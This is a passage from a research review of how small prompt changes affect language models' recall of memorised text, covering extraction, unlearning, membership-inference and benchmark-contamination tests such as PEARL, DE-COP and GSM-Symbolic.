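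That would explain why one token can matter so much, but the evidence is incomplete. The correlation covers all the passages, not only the memorised ones, so the head's bias towards rare tokens is not specific to recitation. The evidence that replacing rarer tokens does more damage consists mainly of examples. Another of the paper's methods, which copies internal values from one run of the model into another, identified different components.

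This small model may also be unusual in having a single memorisation head. Chen, Han and Miyao (2026), in *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels*, disabled attention heads one at a time in models from six families and recorded how much of each memorised sequence changed. They listed the most important fifth of the heads for each type of text, such as code or encyclopaedia articles. In OLMo 3 32B, 1.4% of heads were on every list, compared with none in Pythia 12B. They ran this test only on memorised sequences, so some of these heads may be important for generating any text.

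### Which part of the prompt matters

Raunak and Menezes (2022), in *Finding Memo*, studied a model that translates English into German. They counted a training sentence as memorised if the model produced its full training translation when given at most the first three-quarters of the English. Of 208,242 training sentences, 520 qualified. The researchers then used a second language model to generate five replacements for each word, chosen to fit the sentence, and checked whether the translation stayed the same.

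For English sentences that appeared once in the training data, the model still gave the memorised translation after 43.2% of changes near the end of the sentence, but after only 17.6% of changes in the opening and 12.3% of changes to the first word. Repeating the memorised translation after a change is usually a mistake in this task. The training data paired "Why study in Peru? Spanish Courses" with a German sentence that left out the courses. When the researchers changed "Spanish" to "University" or "Summer", the model still gave the translation without courses. When they changed "Why" to "You", it translated the whole sentence.

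Changes to the end of a sentence often had no effect, partly because a sentence counts as memorised only if the model can produce its translation without seeing the end. The more informative result is that a small change to the opening often stopped the recall. Putting an exclamation mark before the sentence produced a different translation for 339 of the 520 sentences (65%). For "Victor Emmanuel II of Italy", the memorised translation had omitted Italy, and the new one included it. An automatic quality score rose from 55 to 84 for the new translations. Raunak and Menezes had tried five symbols and reported the best one.

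This seems to contradict the finding that later prefix tokens matter more in GPT-Neo, but the tasks differ. A translation model reads the whole source sentence before writing. GPT-Neo continues the text from the end of the prefix, so the last few tokens help determine the next word directly. Tokens at the start of the context can also have a special role. Xu and colleagues found that recall declined sharply when they shifted the prefix, though *Apertus* (2025) reports no such decline in models whose training skipped some tokens in each passage.

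In *Detecting Memorization in Large Language Models*, Slonski (2024) inserted full stops into famous speeches and measured how well Pythia 1B predicted each next word. A full stop after every word badly disrupted recall. With one after every ten words, the model still predicted nearly every word correctly, except the word immediately after each full stop. In a phrase ending "tears and blood", the model gave "blood" a probability of almost 100%. Adding a full stop before "blood" made the model split the probability evenly between "blood" and "sweat".

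In Slonski's test, as in Speicher and colleagues', the model received the correct earlier words at every step. If it had been continuing from its own output, choosing "sweat" at that point might have made the rest of its text depart from the speech altogether.

The altered prefix also has less influence as the model reproduces more of the passage. Huang, Yang and Potts (2024), in *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, trained small Pythia models on planted passages. While a model was reproducing one, they replaced its internal state at a single prefix position with the state from unrelated text, and checked whether the next memorised token changed. The share of tokens that depended on the prefix fell with each step. Later tokens might depend instead on text the model had already written, such as the opening bracket that a closing bracket must match. In a related test,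 a model that had not been trained on the planted passages correctly predicted about a quarter of their tokens, so general language ability can supply some tokens without memorisation.

A model most easily departs from a memorised passage where another continuation is nearly as likely as the memorised one. Lasy, Knees and Woltran (2025), in *Understanding Verbatim Memorization in LLMs Through Circuit Discovery*, looked for such points in 4,047 Wikipedia passages that GPT-Neo 125M had memorised. They shortened each prefix until the output differed from the source. Many of the passages are short biographies of athletes. In one, a full stop after "is a Polish weightlifter" kept the model on the memorised text, while the word "who" led to a different sentence.

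Lasy and colleagues then searched for the smallest set of connections in the model that could account for its behaviour at these points. Connections that could start a recitation could also keep it going, but those that kept it going could not start one. In this small model, at least, the connections that stopped recall on Wikipedia text also stopped it on code, emails and web pages, whereas those that triggered recall were more specific to one type of text.

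### Adding text before an intact prefix

Another kind of change adds text before the prefix and leaves the prefix itself intact. In their results on 50,000 web passages, Satvaty and colleagues distinguish a robust core, which stays extractable whatever comes before the prefix, from a sensitive boundary of passages near the cut-off, which can become extractable or stop being extractable. The size of each group depends on the length of the prefix. The table shows what happened when they added a related document. The last three columns are calculated from the totals and overlaps they report.

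| Model | Prefix length | Extractable from the prefix alone | Still extractable | Lost | Gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 32 tokens | 116 | 88 | 28 | 7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 128 tokens | 659 | 635 | 24 | 37 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 32 tokens | 87 | 65 | 22 | 9 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 128 tokens | 582 | 560 | 22 | 32 |
| Falcon 7B | 32 tokens | 44 | 37 | 7 | 7 |
| Falcon 7B | 128 tokens | 571 | 555 | 16 | 12 |

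With 32-token prefixes, 75–84% of the extractable passages remained extractable when the document was added, compared with 96–97% with 128-token prefixes. For Llama 3 and OLMo 2, more passages stopped being extractable than became extractable when prefixes were short, but the reverse was true when they were long. For Falcon, the two numbers were equal with short prefixes, and slightly more passages were lost than gained with long ones.

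Longer prefixes also made the shifts smaller, so the stability does not come only from passages moving further above the cut-off. In Llama 3 8B, the typical extractable passage had a log-probability 1.24 lower after a related document than after an unrelated one when prefixes were 32 tokens long, and 0.04 lower when they were 128 tokens long.

The cut-off is lenient, at a suffix probability of about one in nine million, so a user would almost never see the passages in the boundary group. But the probabilities of a few passages changed greatly. Llama 3 8B had a 6% chance of continuing one prefix with standard text from a Yellow Pages site. After the researchers added a question about statistics, the suffix's log-probability fell from −2.9 to −49.6, which makes it practically impossible to generate. That 32-token prefix began with an unrelated personal advertisement, so only part of it helped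 to identify the memorised text.

Added text can also make a model more likely to reproduce a passage. With the opening lines of Keats's "Ode on a Grecian Urn" as the prefix, the same model's chance of producing the next lines was about one in 1.7 billion. A document that included a discussion of words for someone who loves silence raised it to about one in 6,700. In another published example, however, the gain did not involve memorisation, because the suffix repeated sentences already in the prefix and the model only had to copy them.

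The kind of added text matters too. Slonski put various texts before famous speeches that Pythia 1B had memorised and measured the loss over roughly the first 20 tokens of each speech. The table converts these losses into an average probability per token (a geometric mean).

| Change | Average probability per token |
|---|---|
| None | 86% |
| The words "Here is a random text" | 86% |
| A false statement of the source | 87% |
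| Five speeches the model had not memorised | 84% |
| Speech placed in the middle of a book | 52% |
| Five versions of the same speech rewritten with synonyms | 40% |
| Five rewritten versions, with the speech itself also rewritten | 28% |

Unrelated speeches and false labels had almost no effect, but lightly rewritten versions of the speech more than halved the probability. Slonski attributes this to the fact that language models also predict text by copying patterns from earlier in the prompt, and the rewritten versions gave them competing words to copy. This could also explain why related documents lowered the probabilities more than unrelated ones did in Satvaty and colleagues' study.

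Chat formatting had a larger effect than any document. Measured memorisation fell substantially in every model when Satvaty and colleagues put the prefix inside a user's message. The model then had to produce the suffix at the start of its own reply, after a marker that never appeared at that point in the training passage. This changes the task from continuing a text to answering a message, so the drop does not mean that the passages were weakly stored.

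### Comparing the output with the source or with earlier output

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Frequency*, concluded that memorised sequences are much more vulnerable to prefix changes than other sequences, the opposite of Stoehr and colleagues' conclusion. They tested eight Pythia models on about 10,000 sequences, each with a 32-token prefix and a 32-token suffix. They shuffled, deleted, inserted or replaced tokens in the prefix, and scored each output by the share of the true suffix's pairs of adjacent tokens that it contained. A sequence counted as memorised if it scored above 0.5 with the prefix unchanged. When they replaced 30 of the 32 prefix tokens, Pythia 12B's score fell by 0.6 for memorised sequences and by 0.01 for the others.

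The conclusion does not follow, because the model's outputs for the other sequences barely resembled the true suffixes to begin with, so they could change completely without lowering the score. This invented example shows how the choice of reference text can reverse the result.

| Passage | Match with the source before the change | Match with the source after | Match with the model's earlier output after |
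|---|---|---|---|
| Memorised | 100% | 60% | 60% |
| Not memorised | 5% | 4% | 20% |

The memorised passage loses 40 percentage points whether it is compared with the source or with the model's earlier output. The other passage loses one point compared with the source and 80 compared with the model's earlier output.

Stoehr and colleagues measured how much the model's output changed. They probably compared the new output with the model's earlier output for both groups of passages, as they did elsewhere in the study. If they had compared it with the source text, passages that matched for at most ten tokens could hardly have lost more matching tokens than passages that matched for 50. Their result and Zhang and colleagues' can therefore both be correct. Altering the prefix removes more source text from the output for memorised passages, which had more of it to lose, but changes the output for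 other passages more overall.

In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, replacing more tokens clearly affected Pythia 12B's predictions. As they increased the number of replaced tokens from two to 16, the entropy of its next-token distribution, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability, rose from 2.6 to 3.5.

A publisher who wants to know whether a changed prompt still yields its text needs to compare the output with the source. Anyone testing whether memorised text is more stable than other text needs to compare each output with what the model wrote before the prompt was changed. The size of the change also matters, because replacing 30 of 32 tokens leaves too little of the passage for the model to identify it reliably. The large drop therefore shows that recall depends on the prompt, but it is little evidence of what small changes do.

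Zhang and colleagues link fragility to redundancy, or how predictable a passage's words are from one another. About 79% of memorised sequences had low redundancy. With half of the prefix altered, Pythia 12B's score fell by 0.16 for low-redundancy sequences and by 0.08 for the rest. But both groups also include sequences that were not memorised. If the groups were similar in size, the low-redundancy group contained nearly four times as many memorised sequences, so altering the prefix could disrupt more recall. Comparing only memorised sequences with equal starting scores would show whether redundancy has its own effect.

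### Noise inside the model

Chen and colleagues left the prompt unchanged and added random numbers to the output of the first layer, typically 10–50% of the size of the original values. They then compared the attention heads' outputs with those from an undisturbed run. The noise had its largest effect in the early layers. In later layers the two runs became more alike again, as if the network were filtering out some of the noise. This recovery was weaker for memorised sequences, so the researchers conclude that memorised text relies on more sensitive pathways.

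This need not conflict with the single-token results. The noise affects every position in the prompt, whereas replacing one token leaves the other 49 intact for the model to use. Chen and colleagues also used a different measure. They compared internal values, which can change a lot without changing the chosen token if that token's logit is far above the next one. The model could therefore show more internal change on a memorised sequence and still produce the same text.

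They also measured how noise changed the distribution of memorisation scores, and found that more capable OLMo models were more robust. But these scores compare the output with the source, so they cannot be used to tell whether memorised output changed more than other output.

Another of their tests suggests that memorised sequences can be recalled from much less than a full prefix. They looked for the smallest number of prefix tokens that still produced the complete 32-token suffix. In Pythia and in StarCoder, a family of models for writing code, fewer than half of the 32 prefix tokens were often enough. Deleting tokens is a milder test than replacing them, since a shorter prompt contains less information but nothing misleading.

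### Altered prompts that extract more text

Most changes to a prefix reduce recall, but combining the results from several versions can extract more memorised text than using just one. In *Towards More Realistic Extraction Attacks*, More, Ganesh and Farnadi (2025) sampled 100,000 sequences from Pythia's training data and prompted the 6.9-billion-parameter model with 50 tokens from each. Masking or removing a few random tokens sharply lowered the share of suffixes that the model reproduced exactly. Yet when they pooled the results from different versions of the prompts, they extracted over 20% more text than from one version alone.

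The two results are consistent because different prompts succeed on different passages. Suppose an intact prompt extracts 100 passages and each of four altered versions extracts only 40, of which 35 are among the original 100. Every altered version does much worse than the original, but if no two versions share a new passage, the five prompts together extract 120. More and colleagues call this turnover "churn". They saw it even when they varied prompt length. Longer prompts extracted more passages on average, but some passages appeared only after a short prompt.

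Many of the new passages probably lie near the boundary that Satvaty and colleagues describe, where a small shift in probability determines whether the model reproduces the suffix. Requiring an exact match increases the turnover. The pooled figure also comes from many attempts, while the figure it is compared with comes from one. Repeated sampling from an unaltered prompt also extracts additional passages, so a fair test of prompt variation would give both methods the same number of attempts.

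Prompt variation matters most for unlearning, which is further training or editing meant to make a model forget a passage. Huang and colleagues tested three unlearning methods on passages that GPT-Neo 125M had memorised. For each passage they made about 1,000 altered prompts, some with one word replaced by a similar one and others starting or ending at a different point. The table shows the average number of tokens recited, using the best result from each set of prompts.

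| Unlearning method | Original prompt | Similar-word changes | Different start or end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training against the passage | 19 | 31 | 35 |
| The same, changing only a few weights | 23 | 34 | 36 |
| Removing selected neurons | 4 | 11 | 14 |

For the two methods based on further training, the share of passages that the model recited in full rose from 22% with the original prompt to 56% with the altered ones. The methods had mostly suppressed the response to one prompt and left much of the stored text in place. The prompts with similar-word changes are stronger evidence of this than those with a different end, because some of the latter included up to 20 tokens of the suffix that the model was supposed to have forgotten. The results also come from the best of about 1,000 prompts, so they show what a persistent tester could recover, not what a typical change would do.

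### Whether memorisation itself adds stability

Limited evidence suggests that strongly memorised text is, on average, more stable than other text under small changes to the input. The only direct comparison of single-token changes comes from one model with 125 million parameters. The results on added documents agree and cover larger models, but they compare strongly extractable passages with weakly extractable ones and do not include text that the models had not memorised.

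None of these studies separates memorisation from confidence. Any continuation in which one token is much more likely than the others at each step should be hard to disturb. A list of the months or a standard mathematical formula might be just as stable, even for a model that had never stored the passage containing it. Stoehr and colleagues suggest that unmemorised text changes easily because the model has several almost equally likely continuations.

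A matched control could settle this. The tester would choose passages that the model cannot have seen in training but continues with the same average probability as the memorised ones. They would then change the same number of tokens, at the same positions, in both sets of prefixes and compare each new output with the one from the unaltered prefix. If the outputs for the memorised passages still changed less, memorisation itself would be giving some protection against the changes. If they changed more, recall would depend on the exact wording of the prefix in a way that ordinary confident prediction does not.

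## Using perturbation to detect memorised data

If a model responded distinctively to small changes in memorised text, an outsider could detect memorisation by altering prompts, without access to the model's weights or training data. In *Memorization or Interpolation?*, Djiré, Kaboré and colleagues (2025) propose such a test. It is based on their perturbation sensitivity hypothesis, that a model's performance on a memorised item falls sharply when the input changes slightly. They expect a gradual decline when the model relies on general ability instead.

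The researchers' main illustration uses OpenAI's GPT-4o. Its continuation of a passage from Shakespeare's *Cymbeline* got abruptly worse once the errors in the prompt passed 2%, while its continuation of a BBC report about a whale, published after the model's release, got steadily worse. A second illustration is less convincing. Amazon's Nova Lite model failed to complete an altered passage from *Harry Potter* but completed an altered Wikipedia text about Albert Einstein. The researchers attribute the Einstein result to general ability, but developers routinely train models on Wikipedia, so the model could equally have memorised the text and recalled it despite the changes.

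### The PEARL procedure

The test, called PEARL, introduces errors by flipping bits, the ones and zeros that encode each character. Flipping one bit can turn "a" into "c" or "!", for example. When the task is to continue a text, PEARL works as follows:

1. Split the text into an input and a reference continuation.
2. Make five altered copies of the input, with errors in 1% to 5% of the tokens.
3. Have the model continue the original input and each altered copy ten times.
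4. Average the similarity between the outputs and the reference at each level of error.
5. Find the largest drop between one level and the next.

If s₀ is the average similarity with no errors and s₅ the average with errors in 5% of the tokens, then

sensitivity = the largest of s₀ − s₁, s₁ − s₂, …, s₄ − s₅

PEARL counts the text as memorised if its sensitivity is above a threshold, which the tester sets using text that the model can't have seen. For a passage from Psalm 65, GPT-4o's six scores were 0.65, 0.18, 0.18, 0.09, 0.10 and 0.09. The largest drop, from 0.65 to 0.18, gives a sensitivity of 0.47.

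Other published scores are harder to interpret. For one programming problem they were 0.71, 0.53, 0.24, 0.76, 0.30 and 0.26. The model did best with errors in 3% of the tokens, so its poor result at 2% probably depended on which characters the errors hit. PEARL makes only one altered copy at each level, so sampling ten outputs averages out run-to-run variation but not the effect of where the errors fall. The reported sensitivity is 0.53, which is closer to the rise from 0.24 to 0.76 than to the largest drop, 0.46, so the calculation seems to have counted improvements as well as drops.

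### Results on Pythia and GPT-4o

Djiré and colleagues first tested the 410-million-parameter version of Pythia. They took 1,000 passages from its training set, the Pile, and fine-tuned the model on them for up to ten rounds to make sure it memorised them. Their controls were 1,000 passages from RefinedWeb, a separate collection of web pages. After ten rounds, PEARL flagged over 20% of the Pile passages and about 2% of the controls at a threshold of 0.2. It flagged more of the Pile passages as fine-tuning continued, but few of the controls throughout.

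They then tested GPT-4o on 100 items each from HumanEval (a widely used set of Python problems), the Bible and *The New York Times*. They chose the thresholds using LBPP, a set of Python problems published after GPT-4o's release.

| Source | Flagged at 0.14 | Flagged at 0.24 | Flagged at 0.29 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 60 | 30 | 23 |
| Bible | 42 | 3 | 2 |
| *The New York Times* | 5 | 1 | 0 |

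The HumanEval result is the most persuasive because the controls are also Python problems, whereas they are a different kind of text from the Bible and the newspaper. The controls are harder than the HumanEval problems, though, and a model that starts with a poor answer has less room to get worse. PEARL also flagged two of the 100 LBPP problems at the strictest threshold, the same number as Bible passages. A lower threshold can only flag more, so at 0.14 there were at least two false positives among the controls, compared with five flagged newspaper items.

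The one newspaper item that PEARL flagged at 0.24 is a list of video headlines, most of which appear twice in a row, so a model can continue the list by copying from the prompt. The headlines also cover events such as the fire at Copenhagen's stock exchange in April 2024, a few weeks before GPT-4o's release, so the list may be too recent to have been in the training data.

When the researchers asked GPT-4o to summarise the items instead of continuing them, PEARL flagged only six of those it had flagged before. They explain that a prompt with a few errors still contains enough information for a summary. PEARL is therefore of little use for tasks where the prompt supplies most of the answer.

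On 100 famous quotations, using the same small Pythia model, PEARL flagged 16 and Schwarzschild and colleagues' compression test flagged 15, with eight in common. Two unrelated tests would share two or three by chance, so the methods agree to some extent, but each missed about half of what the other found.

### Whether a sharp drop implies memorisation

The hypothesis is that memorised items are sensitive, but to detect memorisation, PEARL also relies on the converse, that sensitive items are memorised. The Pythia experiment offers only limited support for this, because ten rounds of recent fine-tuning are a much stronger exposure than most training text receives. Wei and colleagues found that text planted early in training left no measurable trace in a finished model, so PEARL would probably detect less than 20% of ordinary training passages.

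The controls were also not matched to the training data. The Pile mixes web pages with code, scientific papers and other material, and fine-tuning on a sample of it makes a model better at that mixture in general. The increase over successive rounds therefore shows that training had an effect, but not how much of it came from memorising individual passages. Unseen passages from the Pile's test set would have been a matched control.

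PEARL also compares each output with the source text, so a passage that the model never reproduced will look stable, as in Zhang and colleagues' experiments. Some of PEARL's success may therefore come from the score on the unaltered prompt, which is higher for memorised text. Testers could check this by measuring how well that score alone separates the two groups.

Stoehr and colleagues replaced single tokens and found that memorised text can also withstand small changes. PEARL missed nearly 80% of the passages on which Pythia had trained for ten extra rounds. The PEARL study did not measure how many of these Pythia could reproduce, so some may be memorised passages that the errors failed to disrupt.

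Even if the rates of 20% and 2% held for ordinary text, nearly half of PEARL's flags could be false. If a model had memorised 100 of the 1,000 passages tested, PEARL would flag about 20 of those 100 and about 18 of the other 900.

### Memorisation advantage in code models

The same group applied the idea to programming in *Learned or Memorized?* (Djiré, Barr and colleagues, 2026). They aimed to measure "memorization advantage", the gap between a model's performance on material it saw in training and on similar material it did not. Because they had no unseen counterpart for each item, they used the largest drop in performance under perturbation as a substitute. They paraphrased written instructions and gave variables in code random names, then tested eight open models on 19 benchmarks.

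| Test | Typical sensitivity |
|---|---|
| StarCoder on APPS, a set of programming problems | About 0.8 |
| Most program-repair benchmarks | 0.5–0.8 |
| Writing tests for existing code | 0.4–0.7 |
| Defects4J, a set of real bugs in Java programs | 0.2–0.4 |
| Summarising code | Below 0.3 |
| CVEFixes, a set of security flaws and their repairs | Below 0.1 |

The result for StarCoder supports the hypothesis, because its developers included APPS in the training data. But they also included CodeContest, another benchmark in the study, and the model's sensitivity there was much lower. Since the test detected one known training set but missed another, low sensitivity on other benchmarks is weak evidence that they were not in the training data.

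Researchers had long suspected that models were trained on Defects4J and CVEFixes, which are both public. Djiré and colleagues suggest that the models' low sensitivity to changes in this data reflects genuine generalisation, but they acknowledge that seeing an item very many times could also teach a model to tolerate changes to it. This is plausible for public code, which people often copy and edit slightly. If the training data contained several versions of a program with different variable names, renaming the variables again might have little effect on recall.

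High sensitivity is also ambiguous because, as the researchers note, a model may fail on an altered problem through lack of knowledge rather than because it had memorised the original. Stable answers don't guarantee competence either, since a model that called every piece of code vulnerable would give the same answers after any renaming and score close to zero.

### Training a model until it over-memorises

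A more direct way to test whether memorisation causes sensitivity is to compare the same model after different amounts of training. In *Unveiling Over-Memorization in Finetuning LLMs for Reasoning Tasks*, Ruan, Chen and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 100,000 maths examples and compared it after three and ten passes through the data. Both versions did about equally well on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. But the later version's perplexity on the reference solutions was about 4.5 times as high, meaning that the geometric mean of the probabilities it gave to their tokens was about 4.5 times lower.

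Ruan and colleagues call this over-memorisation. A mathematics problem often has several valid solutions, and they argue that the extra training made the model favour solution paths it had memorised and assign low probabilities to others. They then added a harmless remark to the start of each problem.

| Added remark | Accuracy after three passes | Accuracy after ten passes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75.6% | 76.4% |
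| A suggestion to work step by step | 76.7% | 74.7% |
| A promise to find a clear solution today | 72.0% | 70.3% |
| A statement that "we" understand the problem | 73.9% | 72.0% |
| Praise for the question, then the same statement | 73.6% | 72.5% |

On average, the remarks lowered accuracy by 1.5 percentage points after three passes and by 4.0 points after ten. Differences this small could partly reflect run-to-run variation, but the longer-trained version did worse with all four remarks. It also scored about two points lower on average on six other sets of mathematics problems, although it did as well as the earlier version on the two most similar to its training data.

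This is some evidence that excessive training makes a model more sensitive to changes in its prompts. It doesn't directly test the perturbation sensitivity hypothesis, because the altered problems were test questions, not items the model had memorised. Adding the same remarks to problems from the training set, and to matched problems left out of it, would show whether the model is more sensitive to changes in memorised problems.

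### Comparing a passage with its neighbours

A different kind of test alters the passage and measures how probable the altered versions are. Mattern, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2023) developed it in *Membership Inference Attacks against Language Models via Neighbourhood Comparison* because simpler membership tests, which rely only on a passage's probability, can misclassify predictable text as training text.

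Their method creates up to 100 "neighbours" of a passage x by replacing one word at a time with another that fits the context. If L is the loss, the average negative log-probability per token, the test calculates

difference = L(x) − average of L over the neighbours

The passage counts as training text if its loss minus the average loss of its neighbours is below a chosen threshold. For example, if a passage has a loss of 2.1 and its neighbours average 2.6, the difference is −0.5. The model assigns the original wording a noticeably higher probability than near-equivalents that should be about as likely in ordinary writing, which suggests that it trained on the passage.

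A second language model, BERT, proposes the replacement words. If "great" were simply removed from "The movie was great", BERT might suggest "bad", which reverses the meaning. The method therefore keeps the original word but randomly blanks out 70% of the numbers in its embedding, which leaves BERT some information about the word's meaning.

Mattern and colleagues fine-tuned a small version of GPT-2 on half of each of three datasets and used the other halves as controls. The test's score is the chance that it ranks a training passage above an unseen one, so random guessing would score 0.5.

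| Dataset | Score using loss alone | Score using neighbours | Training passages found at a 1% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries | 0.64 | 0.79 | 8.3% |
| Tweets | 0.60 | 0.77 | 7.4% |
| Wikipedia | 0.52 | 0.62 | 2.3% |

Replacing one word worked better than replacing two or three. Replacing two or three roughly halved the share of news summaries the test detected. Even in the best case, the test missed more than 90% of training passages at a false positive rate of 1%.

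The robustness of memorised text is less of a problem for neighbour comparison than for PEARL. PEARL checks whether the model can still produce the continuation after a change, whereas neighbour comparison includes the probability of the changed word. A model might complete the passage correctly after a word is replaced and still assign the replacement a very low probability.

### Membership tests on larger models

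The neighbour test works much worse on models that have not been through this kind of fine-tuning. *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (Duan, Suri and colleagues, 2024) reports results for five membership tests on Pythia models with up to 12 billion parameters, using passages from the Pile's training and test sets. Across model sizes, the neighbour test scored between 0.499 and 0.511 on the Pile as a whole, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. Replacing a word therefore raised the loss by about as much for training passages as for unseen ones. Any extra sensitivity to wording caused by memorisation was too small for the test to detect in a typical passage.

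The best of the five tests compared the model's loss with that of another language model, but it scored only 0.558 on the largest Pythia. *Context-Aware Membership Inference Attacks against Pre-trained Large Language Models* (2024) reports similarly small gains from a newer method, which scored 0.57 on scientific papers in Pythia 2.8B, the same as the simple loss test.

Duan and colleagues give two main reasons for the weak results. The first is that models usually train on their data about once, which leaves little trace of most passages. Detection scores rose for models that had trained on the same data several times. The second is that unseen text overlaps heavily with training text. In unseen biomedical papers, 41% of seven-word sequences appeared somewhere in the training data, and in unseen code 77% did.

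The choice of controls can make a test look much better than it is. When Duan and colleagues replaced the unseen Wikipedia passages with articles created from August 2023 onwards, the best test's score on the largest model rose from 0.58 to 0.80. The newer articles covered newer subjects, so the test was partly detecting when the articles were written.

They also replaced a single random token in training passages. At a threshold that flagged 10% of ordinary unseen passages, their best test flagged fewer than 1% of these altered training passages. A tester with a slightly different edition of a text could therefore wrongly conclude that a model never trained on it. The result does not show that memorised passages are especially sensitive to small changes, since a random token is improbable in any text. A fair comparison would make the same replacement in unseen passages.

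Better tests help only up to a point. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) used a method too expensive for most testers. For each model under test, they trained 128 similar models on random halves of a dataset. They could compare the loss on any passage between models trained on it and models not trained on it. This comparison is close to Feldman's definition of memorisation.

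Models with 10 million to 1 billion parameters gave scores between 0.55 and 0.70 after one pass through a typical amount of data. In a separate experiment, the score for a 140-million-parameter model rose from 0.57 after one pass to 0.80 after ten. These results are for average passages; heavily repeated ones are easier to detect.

Detecting that a passage was in the training data is weak evidence that anyone could extract it. Hayes and colleagues examined the 1,000 passages that their test ranked as most likely to be training text, and 713 of them were. Even the easiest of these to extract would have taken about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success.

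### Asking a model to pick out the original

The neighbour test needs token probabilities, which many commercial systems do not provide, but a multiple-choice quiz needs only the model's answers. In *DE-COP*, Duarte, Zhao and colleagues (2024) showed models a passage from a book alongside three paraphrases by Claude 2 and asked which was the exact text. Models tend to favour certain answer positions, so the researchers repeated each question with the options in all 24 possible orders. They then compared the models' accuracy on each book with their average accuracy on books published from 2023 onwards, which the models could not have seen.

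When asked to pick the original passage from four versions, ChatGPT chose correctly for nearly 80% of passages from *The Hobbit*, where guessing would give 25%. The method identified suspected training books with an average accuracy of 72% on models whose output probabilities are unavailable. People struggled with the same questions for both old and new books, which suggests that the originals were not obvious from their style.

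Using newer books as controls has the weakness that Duan and colleagues found with newer Wikipedia articles. The paraphrases are also a concern, because flaws in them can reveal the right answer to a model that hasn't memorised the book. *Copyright Detection in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the published data contained error messages and unfinished sentences, and that some paraphrases were only 20% as long as the original and others 250%. If such flaws were equally common for old and new books, they would raise both scores and might not create a false difference between them.

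Golchin and Surdeanu (2023), in *Data Contamination Quiz*, make the options more alike by changing only individual words. One question offers a news summary stating that a hotel chain "is investing £35m in opening three new hotels", three versions with synonyms, and a fifth option, "none". GPT-4 writes the altered versions. To correct for the model's preference for some positions, the researchers first run the quiz with four altered versions and no original to find which positions it chooses less often than chance. They then put the original in each of those positions in turn and keep the best result.

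If the model picks the original in a share p of the questions, and picked the same position in a share q when it held an altered version, the lower estimate of memorisation is

(p − q) ÷ (1 − q)

For example, if p is 55% and q is 10%, the lower estimate is 50% and the upper estimate is the uncorrected share, 55%. Keeping the best of several positions raises both estimates somewhat, because chance variation will favour one position even if the model has memorised nothing.

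The correction also can't detect a preference for the original's style, because the first quiz contains no originals. In the hotel example, one altered version has the chain "allocating £35m for the opening of" its hotels, which is clumsier than the real summary. A model might reject it for that reason alone. To measure how often this happens, a tester would need to run the same quiz on similar text that the model has never seen.

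## Altered versions of published test questions

The tests in the previous section are meant to detect whether a model was trained on a given text. If the text is a test question, that training may have inflated the model's score. To check, researchers edit a published question so that the correct answer changes, then compare scores on the two versions. Unlike the rewordings described earlier, which keep the correct answer, these edits make a recalled answer wrong.

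### A worked example

In one of the school maths problems in GSM8K, a toy collection has 31 building blocks, 8 stuffed animals and 9 stacking rings, and a tube of bouncy balls brings the total to 62. The tube holds 62 − 31 − 8 − 9 = 14 balls. The table shows two invented edits to the problem and what a model would answer if it relied on recall.

| Version | Correct answer | Recalling the answer | Recalling the method |
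|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 14 | 14 | 14 |
| 36 blocks, 12 animals, 10 rings and 75 toys in total | 17 | 14 | 17 |
| Original numbers, but the owner gives away 5 rings before buying the balls | 19 | 14 | 14 |

A model that reasons through each version should get all three right. Changing the numbers exposes a model that recalls the original answer, but not one that recalls the method. A new condition can expose both. Wrong answers can also suggest what went wrong, which an accuracy score doesn't show. A model that answers 14 to the second version has probably recalled the original answer, while 27 looks more like a subtraction error.

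### GSM-Symbolic and its critics

In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 GSM8K questions into templates and generated 50 versions of each, with new names and numbers. Most of the 25 models they tested did worse on the new versions. Gemma 2 9B fell from 87% to an average of 79.1%, but GPT-4o fell only from 95% to 94.9%. Changing only the names had less effect than changing the numbers. The researchers suggested that some models had trained on the original questions. They also hypothesised that language models copy reasoning steps from their training data and are incapable of genuine logical reasoning.

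ICLR Blogposts' *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* points out that a score based on 100 questions is imprecise. Gemma's 87 correct answers are compatible with a true success rate of about 79% to 92%. By this analysis, only four of the 25 models had significantly different scores on the two sets, and one of those, Llama 3 8B, did better on the new versions. The results for Gemma 7B and Llama 3 8B, two of the four, are doubtful because the published table gives each base model and its chat version identical averages and standard deviations on the new questions, which suggests a copying error. The analysis did find weak evidence of a general decline when it combined models from different families.

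That analysis treated the two sets of questions as unrelated, although every new version comes from one of the originals. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, reran 20 of the open-weight models and used a statistical method that lets each template have its own difficulty. Eight models showed a significant change. If the edits had no effect, about one of the 20 would do so by chance, so the edits probably did affect some models.

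The new versions also contain larger numbers, so recall is not the only possible cause. In the template for the toy question, the total ranges from 100 to 500 and the number of balls from 85 to 200, so the template can't produce the original question. An ICLR Blogposts article estimated from a separate addition test that Phi-3.5 Mini would get all the arithmetic right 82.1% of the time with these ranges, compared with 86.6% with ranges closer to the original. This 4.5-percentage-point difference is equal to most of the model's 5.9-point drop on GSM-Symbolic as a whole, though one template may not be typical.

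Długosz and colleagues confirmed that numbers were larger across the whole dataset. Adjusting for this made the change in scores non-significant in four of the eight models. Phi-2 provides more direct evidence, because its scores on the original and new questions no longer differed significantly when it wrote a short program and a computer did the arithmetic. For Gemma 2B, a format that listed the known quantities before the solution had the same effect, which suggests that the model had trouble keeping track of which number belonged to which object. Gemma 2 9B and Mathstral 7B are the only models whose drop the researchers attribute to patterns learned in training, mainly because they found no other explanation.

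### Irrelevant details

The largest drops in Mirzadeh and colleagues' study came from adding a detail that should not affect the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct total is 190, but two models subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Adding such details reduced GPT-4o's accuracy from 94.9% to 63.1% and Phi-3 Mini's from 80.7% to 18%, drops far too large to be chance.

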